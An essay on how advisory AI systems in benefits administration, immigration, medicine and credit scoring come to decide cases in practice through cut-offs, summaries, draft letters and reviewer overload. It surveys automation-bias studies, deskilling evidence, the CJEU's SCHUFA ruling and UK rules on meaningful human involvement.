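# How advisory AI systems come to decide in compliance, law, medicine and finance, and how institutions can stay accountable

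## What it means for advice to become the decision

Insurers, hospitals, banks, public agencies and courts use software that officially only advises. It scores, flags, summarises or drafts, and a person signs the decision. A hypothetical case at a benefits agency shows how this usually works.

A claim for a disability allowance arrives with 140 pages of medical notes. Software compares it with past claims and estimates a 0.74 chance that the claimant fails the conditions. The agency pays any claim below 0.70 without further checks, so this one joins a queue. Eleven days later an officer opens it and finds a half-page summary of the notes and a refusal letter that needs only her signature. She reads both, corrects a date and signs.

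Officially, the officer refused the claim. She had the right to grant it, and the software could not have stopped her. But she saw the file only because of the cut-off, and would never have heard of the claimant if the score had been 0.60. Most of what she knew about the case came from the summary, and the letter was already drafted as a refusal.

Software of this kind is decision support, which supplies a score, flag, summary, draft or recommendation to a person who is officially the decision-maker. *When is a decision automated?*, a legal taxonomy, describes automated systems in public administration similarly, as assisting and informing officials in many ways rather than deciding alone. The decision-maker is the reviewer, who must check the output before it takes effect. An override is a final outcome that departs from the output, and the override rate is overrides as a share of the cases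 a reviewer has seen.

The distinction that matters most comes from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A superior can always reverse her subordinate. She will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because overruling him blind risks picking something worse. In their model her expected payoff is

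$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

Here $E$ is the probability that the superior learns enough to choose for herself, $e$ is the probability that the subordinate does, $B$ is the value to her of her own best choice, $\alpha$ is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's preferred choice, and $g_P(E)$ is the disutility of her effort to learn. The middle term represents the subordinate's real authority, which he has when he is informed, she is not, and she rubber-stamps his proposal. If an officer properly studies one file in ten and software has a proposal for nearly every file, the software's proposals settle close to 90% of the files, even though she keeps her full right to overrule them.

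The model fits advisory software imperfectly, because its subordinate has a career and private interests and software has neither. But $\alpha$ still applies, as the match between what the designers chose to predict and what the agency is supposed to decide. Where the match is close, signing a recommendation unread does little harm and saves effort, so the model does not imply that every rubber stamp is a failure.

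Drift of authority occurs when real authority gradually moves to an advisory system without anyone deciding to move it. Workload can contribute to this, as can automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

### Four outputs that can settle a case

A score has no effect until someone sets a cut-off. The cut-off then decides every case on the side that nobody reviews, and an agency that moves it from 0.70 to 0.65 changes outcomes without anyone considering an individual case. The choice of what to predict comes before the cut-off. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that authority often begins before any final decision, when need is turned into a predicted cost, merit into a score, and opportunity into an eligibility threshold. An officer who disputes a score of 0.74 is still arguing in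 those terms, and she is seldom in a position to object that the score measures the wrong thing.

Triage sorts cases by urgency or risk, often with a flag or a place in a queue. It gives no view on a case's merits, but it settles who gets looked at, when and how closely. The UK Home Office's IPIC tool (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) uses a set of rules to pick out immigration records, suggest the next action to consider and list the results in order of priority. When someone requested its details under freedom-of-information law, the department told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's information regulator, that IPIC only makes recommendations and never proposes granting or refusing an application. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the department's argument for secrecy, which was that people who knew the rules could get themselves ranked "extremely low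 priority, thereby effectively evading lawful enforcement action". If a low enough rank means no enforcement, the ranking decides the outcome of those cases.

*Is That Your Final Decision?*, a legal paper on multi-stage decisions, argues that automation at an early stage can rule out later outcomes despite human input. It also argues that a process with adequate human input overall can still handle some groups of people entirely by machine.

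A summary can decide a case by what it leaves out. Many current systems retrieve documents before they generate text. They convert the query and each document into lists of numbers, rank the documents by how close they are to the query, and use only the top few. If the system uses ten documents and a specialist's letter ranks eleventh, the summary will not reflect the letter, and the officer cannot see that it was in the file. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which is about research teams, observes that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives are shown can shape a decision without having the authority to approve it.

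When an AI system drafts a decision, the draft needs only a signature. A reviewer can approve it in seconds, but rejecting it means going back to the notes, working out the reasons from scratch and writing another letter. A participant in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in three domains, described a milder version of this, in which the AI recommendation "becomes the starting point".

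Officials gained power over rulers by routing and drafting documents long before software existed. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws examples from imperial China. After the An Lushan rebellion, the Tang emperors wanted military orders to move faster than the civil service could carry them, so they gave the job to palace eunuchs. These messengers came to choose which reports reached the emperor first. They could influence a decision without forging anything, because a famine report that arrived after the emperor had approved a campaign came too late to affect his decision. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. The paperwork was too much for one man, so secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document, which the emperor could approve in vermilion ink or rewrite. According to the official Ming history,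 he approved whatever they proposed.

The comparison shows clearly that someone can keep the final say while losing control. It is weaker evidence about software, because eunuchs and secretaries had ambitions and the scholars who wrote the histories were the eunuchs' rivals. Niu also concedes that modern officials mostly submit voluntarily, for efficiency.

### Mapping a workflow

An examiner can find out who or what actually decides a case by mapping the file's path from arrival to outcome and asking four questions at each step. Who or what can end the case here? What information goes on to the next step? What happens if nobody acts? What extra work or risk does a reviewer take on by disagreeing? For the disability claim, the answers might be as follows.

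| Step | What can end the case | What passes on | If nobody acts | Cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score and cut-off | The software, by clearing any claim below 0.70 | One number | The agency pays cleared claims | No reviewer is present |
| Queue | Nothing, but a claimant may give up | A place in line | The claim waits, unpaid | Taking a file out of turn |
| Summary | Nothing directly | Half a page out of 140 | The officer works from the half page | An hour or more with the notes |
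| Draft letter | The officer's signature | The refusal and its reasons | The claim becomes overdue | A new letter and a written justification |

The agency's organisation chart would show only the signature. The map also shows the burden of dissent, which Niu illustrates with an older story. The Qin minister Zhao Gao presented a deer at court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer. In an office, someone who disagrees may have to fill in a text box, which takes little effort once, but the effort adds up when it happens forty times a day.

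The evidence on the same questions is mixed for IPIC. An accepted recommendation takes effect only after staff enter it in the casework system, so nothing happens to the person if nobody acts. The Home Office says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject them where the action is inappropriate. However, Privacy International, a campaign group that has seen disclosed material on the tool, reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The ICO accepted the Home Office's account in a dispute about releasing documents, not in an audit of how caseworkers behave. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the regulator on 18 August 2025, challenges the tool directly, and lawyers quoted by the group allege that officials sometimes accept recommendations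 without giving any reasons. None of this proves that officials defer to the tool, but the requirement to explain only rejections is a reason to examine whether they do.

### A thousand files

Suppose the software assesses 1,000 such claims. It clears 700, which the agency pays without review, and flags 300 for refusal. Officers review all 300 and reverse 6, an override rate of 2%. The final decision differs from the software's in 0.6% of the 1,000 claims. An agency that reports only the 2% leaves out the 700 claims in which the decision matched the software's because no officer reviewed them. All six overrides also favour the claimant. Officers never review cleared claims, so they cannot override one that the software cleared wrongly.

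The 0.6% figure could mean that the reviewers defer to the software or that the software is rarely wrong. Suppose the software wrongly flagged 6 of the 300 files and the officers found all 6. They did their job perfectly. Now suppose it wrongly flagged 60 and they found only 6, so 54 people lost an allowance they were due. Agreement on the reviewed files is 98% in both cases. The two offices differ in whether an officer would have refused the same claim if the draft had been an approval, and the agreement rate can't show that. To find out, someone has to establish the right answer independently or watch what officers do with outputs already known to be wrong.

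The same ambiguity undermines the statistical half of Niu's paper. Niu studied ten advanced democracies over 2016–2024, with 80 country-years in the main models, to test whether more digitised public services were associated with a lower chance that a public database recorded any AI incident in a country. A rise of 0.1 in the UN's online-services index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in that chance the following year. This estimate is significant only at the loose 10% level. A second model's estimate is significant at the 5% level, but that model has to drop four countries whose record never changed, which leaves six countries and 48 observations. Digitisation did not predict the rate of incidents per head.

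The database holds only incidents that became public, so a country that prevents failures looks the same as one that conceals them. Niu acknowledges this and calls the exercise a plausibility probe. In addition, neither variable measures whether an official signed a draft. The correlations therefore lend almost no support to the claim that advice turns into decisions, and the argument has to rest on the mechanism and the cases.

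### Who takes the blame

When a file goes wrong, the officer who signed it appears responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who bears the blame when an automated system over which they had limited control fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator.

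Elish's main cases are accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a steam generator tank. Operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them, and they shut off pumps that the automatic system had started. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, speed sensors iced over and the aircraft reverted to manual control. Two of the pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. All 228 people aboard died, and American coverage focused on the crew. US aviation rules make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft, but Elish remarks that control has spread through the system without responsibility spreading with it.

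Elish writes about public perception of blame rather than legal liability, and she notes that automation has made flying significantly safer. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, whose overdoses came to light slowly, after months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. Wrong refusals also come to light slowly, one letter at a time, so by her reasoning not every claims officer need become a crumple zone.

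Niu applies the term to a lawyer who filed precedents that ChatGPT had invented. This stretches the term, because the lawyer could have looked the cases up. It fits better when the person who has to present the system's output has no way to check it. In one arrangement that *From Tool to Agent* describes, the system had authority over the consequential decision, and employees had to explain the result to customers.

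### Drift and delegation

An institution may have good reason to let software decide. Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" for a formal transfer, in which the agent receives the right to choose and the principal gives up the right to overrule. The principal loses control but has less work to do. An institution can also drift into the same division of labour without anyone having weighed the loss of control against the reduced work. Ji, writing about people's life choices, borrows a contrast from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit that also applies to institutions. One can confront a consequential change and take it up as one's own, or enter it through inertia and procedural momentum.

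*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a software project whose operator deliberately handed AI agents the writing of code and much of its technical review. She kept control of what became lasting project context and what went into production, and kept production data out of the agents' reach. She did not inspect the code line by line. Adding another reviewer also created work for her, because she had to judge what it had examined and what its findings could support. This is a single project, and people can run software before releasing it but have no comparable way to test a refusal letter. These limits are one reason to follow *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* in delegating routine, reversible actions broadly and asking for stronger authorisation where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

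Both arrangements can exist among the same 1,000 files. Suppose the agency sampled past claims below 0.70, found few errors, judged the loss smaller than the cost of opening 700 files, and approved the rule in writing with a date for review. The software then decides those 700 claims by delegation, even though nobody opens the files. Suppose also that a person still signs every letter for the other 300, but the officers have stopped reading the medical notes. If nobody approved refusing claims based on half a page, and officers just came to do it to get through the day's queue, then authority over those 300 has drifted.

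## Why reviewers stop checking and institutions come to depend on the system

An officer who stops reading the medical notes may be using her time sensibly. In Aghion and Tirole's model, checking takes effort, and a superior does only as much as is worth that effort. A rational superior can end up checking almost nothing, and she checks even less when her workload grows or a deadline approaches. Experiments on doctors also show that people sometimes follow bad advice even with the evidence against it in front of them, a problem the model leaves out.

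### How much checking is worth the effort

An adviser who is informed with probability $e$, and whose choices are worth $\alpha B$ to the superior, gives her an expected $\alpha e B$ before she studies a case. Study is worth the difference between that and $B$, the value of her own best choice. She should raise $E$, her own chance of being informed, until the next gain in certainty costs as much as it brings:

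$$g'(E) = B(1-\alpha e)$$

Here $g$ is the disutility of her effort, and the adviser decides a share $(1-E)e$ of the cases. A better adviser gains real authority both because he has more proposals to make and because she has less reason to check them.

The paper gives no numerical values. As an illustration, let the cost be $g(E) = cE^2/2$, so that each further gain in certainty is harder to achieve than the last, and let $B/c$ be 0.9. Then $E = 0.9(1-\alpha e)$.

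| Situation | $E$ | Share the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|
| Middling adviser ($e = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.8$) | 0.54 | 23% |
| Same adviser, checking costs twice as much | 0.27 | 37% |
| Same adviser, three times as many files | 0.18 | 41% |
| Strong adviser ($e = \alpha = 0.95$) | 0.09 | 87% |

The strong adviser decides 87% of cases, and the superior is right to let him. When she approves without reading, she loses on average 5% of what her own best choice would have brought, and studying every file closely would take more effort than avoiding that loss is worth.

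She checks too little when she overestimates $\alpha$. Suppose she believes it is 0.95 when it is really 0.6. She studies 9% of the cases and leaves 87% to the adviser, whereas with the true figure she would study 39% and leave him 58%. After subtracting her effort, she expects about $0.91B$ per case but gets about $0.60B$. Checking at the right rate would raise that only to $0.65B$, because closer checking cannot make up for an adviser this poor. She most needs to find out that $\alpha$ is 0.6 so that she can replace him.

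In the paper, both sides know $\alpha$, but an agency has to estimate it, largely from the files its officers have studied properly. If officers study 9% of 300 flagged files, the agency has about 27 to work from. The less they check, the less the agency learns about whether they need to check. $B$ measures value to the superior, so a wrongly refused claimant's loss counts only as far as the agency chooses to count it. A level of checking that suits the agency can still be much too low for the people it refuses.

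The row with three times as many files follows the paper's treatment of overload, in which one superior oversees $m$ subordinates and her cost depends on her total effort. The condition becomes $g'(mE) = B(1-\alpha e)$. With the illustrative cost function, when the number of files triples, each file gets a third as much attention, and the adviser's share rises from 23% to 41% even though his advice is no better.

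Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to overload its managers somewhat, because a busy manager can credibly promise to leave subordinates alone, and subordinates who expect fewer interventions work harder to find good proposals. Software does not try harder when its reviewers are busy, so an agency that overloads them loses control and gets little or no extra initiative in exchange.

Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the superior starts investigating only when the proposal arrives, and the decision brings in value only until a fixed date. Let $T$ be the time left and $h$ the rate at which she would find the answer when she starts reading. If she doesn't discount the future, she should approve the proposal unread whenever

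$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \ge hT$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.8 and $h$ at 0.5 per hour, she approves unread anything with eight hours or less left. With $\alpha$ at 0.95, the limit rises to 38 hours. The model fits decisions that lose value when delayed, such as a hold on a suspicious payment, better than a disability claim.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The superior in the model signs because she has no better information. Automation bias is harder to excuse. Researchers usually test for it by planting errors.

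In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, alongside a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

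That drop is striking, but the setting was artificial, and a clinic would not accept a working tool with an error rate anywhere near 30%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing. It concludes more generally that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

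Language models give advice in prose, with reasons, and newer trials have planted errors in that advice too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

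Blinded assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed-advice group received errors in only three. If the sound advice in the other three helped both groups equally, the gap on the flawed cases would be about 28 points.

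That figure still overstates the trial's evidence of automation bias, because no group worked without advice. Some of the gap may come from correct recommendations helping the control group, and the trial can't separate this from the harm done by wrong ones. It does show that participants' performance still depended on the quality of the advice after a course in critical evaluation.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians that used a similar design with ChatGPT-5.1, but gave all of them three flawed recommendations out of six. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The control group's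 deference therefore depended partly on what appeared next to the advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied citations in AI answers. They built CORA, a system that answers questions and cites passages it retrieves from dermatology guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited text, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

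In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions, as they corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched 64.3% of the time. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time, a figure that would have been near zero if they had simply deferred to CORA.

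Both figures varied with whether physicians thought the cited passages supported CORA's answer. They adopted correct advice in 76.9% of cases where they judged at least one passage supportive, and in 34% where they did not. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a passage seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of 25 where none did. Developers add citations so that readers can check an answer, but here physicians seem to have relied on an apparently relevant passage instead of checking.

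The finding on resistance is tentative because it is based on 48 decisions, and nobody assigned good or bad citations at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor whom the answer had already persuaded may have judged the passage generously, in which case the rating would result from deference rather than cause it. Chanda and colleagues call for an experiment that would settle this by varying the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately.

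Results look much better for tools that make few errors, but they depend heavily on the denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial, run by the model's developers, in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without its help. It reports harm from adopting a wrong prediction in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 observations, and a pathologist can adopt a wrong prediction only when one is shown. The harm rate among those 120 is 10%, which is the figure to compare with Dratsch and colleagues' results and is still far milder than what they found.

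### Reviewers who resist

In some tasks, experience helps reviewers avoid being misled by AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers judged the scans that had false markings unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. But the study is small, with 30 readings per group, and very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were still misled fairly often, so seniority alone is not much of a safeguard.

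The most useful counter-evidence comes from real decisions outside medicine. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child-welfare hotline workers, who decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. According to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), the workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of risk, even though an override required a supervisor's approval.

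Lee and colleagues also cite a study by Cheng and colleagues of workers using a family screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward, but the workers' judgment narrowed it to 9%. Neither finding shows how many errors got through, but both are evidence against the idea that a person reviewing a score has no effect.

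Lee and colleagues' experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2021–2022 admissions cycle. They trained two models on slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate overall but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the admissions officer saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even where the models disagreed substantially.

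In both settings, reviewers have more than the score to judge by. A hotline worker has the allegation itself, and an admissions officer has essays and recommendation letters. The university also used no cut-offs, so no score could end an application, though officers could use scores to decide which files to read earlier. The claims officer at the benefits agency works under nearly opposite conditions, with half a page, a draft refusal and a queue. We therefore can't assume that the reassuring result applies to her, or that the admissions officers behave as she does.

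The freedom to use judgment probably also matters. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. They take this as a sign of what goes wrong when oversight is mechanical. People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and discount good advice after seeing the algorithm make an error. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access to it can hardly have been copying its answers.

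### How an institution becomes dependent

An officer can decide to read more carefully, but her institution may have arranged its work so that she can't. The model offers a possible explanation of how this happens, with the benefits agency as a hypothetical case.

Suppose 200 flagged files arrive each working day and each officer has 400 minutes to review them. Reading the notes and writing a decision takes 80 minutes per file, so an officer completes five files a day and the agency needs 40 officers. The system's summary and draft letter cut this to ten minutes per file. Managers see that an officer can now complete 40 files a day and make that the target.

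Before the target, she could spend the time the software saved on doubtful cases. Now, reading one set of notes in full puts her seven files behind. Nobody has told her not to check, but she can meet the target only if she accepts the summary nearly every time. In the terms of the model, the burden of checking has increased while the quality of the advice has stayed the same.

The agency then stops replacing officers who leave. Five could handle the files at the new speed, but it keeps eight to be safe. This reduction can be legitimate. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening that Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the scan-reading workload by 44% while cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. A screening programme with such results has good reason to use the radiologists' time elsewhere, but it will need that time back if it ever has to work without the system.

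During an outage at the agency, eight officers working from the notes complete 40 files a day, and 160 are left over. After ten working days the backlog is 1,600 files. Even when the software returns, the officers can clear only 120 more files a day than arrive, so catching up takes nearly three weeks. The agency still has the right to switch the software off, but it can't keep it off for long, and its managers know this when someone reports that the summaries have been leaving out specialists' letters.

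When there are fewer officers, there are also fewer colleagues to ask. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants said that the decision remained theirs. Some also said that limited access to colleagues made language models more useful, but also made doctors more likely to accept a suggestion without enough cross-checking. These are opinions about the risk from people who work in that position, not measurements of it.

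Officers may also have lost the skill to read the notes themselves when the agency needs it. An officer who has worked from summaries for three years may take two hours over notes that once took her 80 minutes, and she may miss more in them. Clinics can measure such a loss directly in colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the screen during an examination. They can compare how many growths a doctor finds without the software before and after a period of using it.

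A 2025 study at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies that experienced endoscopists did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The obvious explanation is that doctors had come to rely on the markings and looked less carefully without them.

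But the study was observational, and a comparison of two periods also reflects anything else that changed between them, such as the mix of patients or how busy the clinics were. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of procedures. A change in attention or habit seems at least as likely, and might reverse quickly. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal from one before-and-after study.

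In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before the software was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the share was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven inexperienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced group's final share was no different from its initial one.

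This evidence is better than the Polish study in that the same doctors went through all three phases, but they all did so in the same order. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group was also still training, and nearly two years of practice might have been expected to improve their results, so unchanged results could hide a small loss of skill. However, time in the study did not predict detection.

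For the experienced group, the plausible effects range from a noticeable decline (an odds ratio of 0.76) to a slight gain (1.12). The fall in the Polish study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that range, although the two studies counted different things. Together they leave the question open, and neither tested what happens after years of use or to people who learned the job with the software already in place, which are the situations an agency would face.

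Finally, the agency comes to depend on its supplier, because its cut-off, letter templates and several years of past scores are all based on one company's product. In the admissions experiment, two models that differed only in their training data disagreed about the rank of most applicants. This suggests that if the company updated its model, or the agency switched to a competitor's equally accurate one, many claimants could move to the other side of the cut-off without any improvement in overall accuracy.

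To find out which model was right about those claimants, someone would have to decide a sample of the claims from the full notes. At 80 minutes each, 500 claims would take 100 working days of officers' time. The agency has eight officers, each with a target of 40 files a day, so it is likely to accept the update and renew the contract.

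## When the law treats advice as a decision

An institution can rely on a score for nearly every outcome and still call the score advice. That label matters in law because many rules on automated decisions apply only when software alone makes the decision. The leading European Union case on this distinction began with a refused loan.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely someone is to do things such as repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but claimed trade secrecy over the factors and their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

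OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. The commissioner rejected the complaint, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court needed to know whether Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applied to SCHUFA. Article 22 protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if those decisions change their legal position or affect them to a similar degree. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health or finances.

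The Wiesbaden court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21). Under the ruling, Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says a decision "may include a measure", and the court considered this broad enough to cover a calculated score. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, which satisfied the condition on processing. In assessing the score's effect, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

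Under this reading, the decision is made before anyone at the bank opens the file. Ordinarily, a case falls outside Article 22 when a reviewer's involvement means the decision is not "solely" automated. Here any reviewer at the bank became involved after the decision, and the bank's conduct mattered only as evidence of how much the outcome depended on the score.

The court also argued that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, even though it knew how it had calculated the score. The bank might owe her that explanation but generally could not give it, because it did not know how the score worked. Two companies could also get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

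The ruling did not settle whether SCHUFA had broken the law. Article 22 permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German provision on scoring gave SCHUFA that legal authorisation. That court had serious doubts because the provision regulates how companies use scores but not how they create them.

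### Objections to the ruling

The ruling depends on how lenders behave, which the CJEU did not investigate. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, observes that the CJEU relied on the referring court's description of that behaviour. The judgment gives no refusal rate, so a court dealing with a different score or group of lenders would need its own evidence.

It would also have to decide how much reliance is enough. A commentary on Mondaq, a site for legal articles, raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice and which features would reveal it. Refusal in almost all cases is sufficient, but the judgment leaves open whether refusal in 70% of cases would be.

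Another difficulty is deciding who bears the duty to comply with Article 22. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, read the judgment as placing it on the scoring agency. But the agency's legal position then depends on its customers' habits, since the same score could be a decision at a bank that follows it and advice at a bank that doesn't. If OQ gets someone at SCHUFA to review her case, that person can correct the score but cannot grant the loan.

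The gap argument is good evidence that somebody should owe OQ an explanation. It is weaker evidence that the calculation was the decision, since a legislature could also close the gap by making agencies give lenders the reasons behind each score. But the court had no such rule to apply, and a narrower reading would have left her without an explanation from either company.

Its reasoning is most convincing where one organisation produces the score and another signs off on the decision. The benefits agency in the earlier example both runs the software and refuses the claim, so it can't say that somebody else holds the missing information. In that case, the main question is whether the officer's involvement is real enough that the decision isn't "solely" automated.

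### Article 22 after the omnibus proposals

According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require meaningful human involvement for a decision to fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. A reviewer who approves every score without considering it does not meet that requirement. The authorities also treat the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, and the CJEU took the same view in the SCHUFA case.

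In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, says it moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

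The change appears to have lost support among governments. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where member states negotiate, seemed to drop it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22, though the summary may be incomplete.

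None of it is law yet. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* notes that the European Parliament has not yet adopted its position. Members have proposed 1,840 amendments, and the lead negotiators want committee votes before February 2027, according to the Croatian business magazine Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?* (2026). For now, institutions have to follow the existing Article 22 as the CJEU interprets it.

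### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law, and its rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). Institutions may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they tell those people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

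Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. An institution that uses such data in an automated decision needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual need or legal authority. The quality of the human review therefore determines whether the safeguards apply to a typical loan, and for a disability claim based on medical notes it may determine whether the agency's decision process is lawful.

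The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires institutions to consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can also specify which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

The regulator, the ICO, gives some of the detail in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the guidance, a reviewer should assess the decision while there is still time to change it, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. She should also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and should take the relevant data into account.

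These conditions apply to every decision. If a manager checks one file in twenty, the other nineteen have had no human involvement, and designing the system beforehand doesn't count. The ICO also expects a record of how the person took part.

One of the draft's examples shows how much it leaves to judgment. Software flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the attendance data before deciding to issue a warning. The draft counts this as meaningful involvement but gives no details of how long the manager spent or how often managers decide against a warning.

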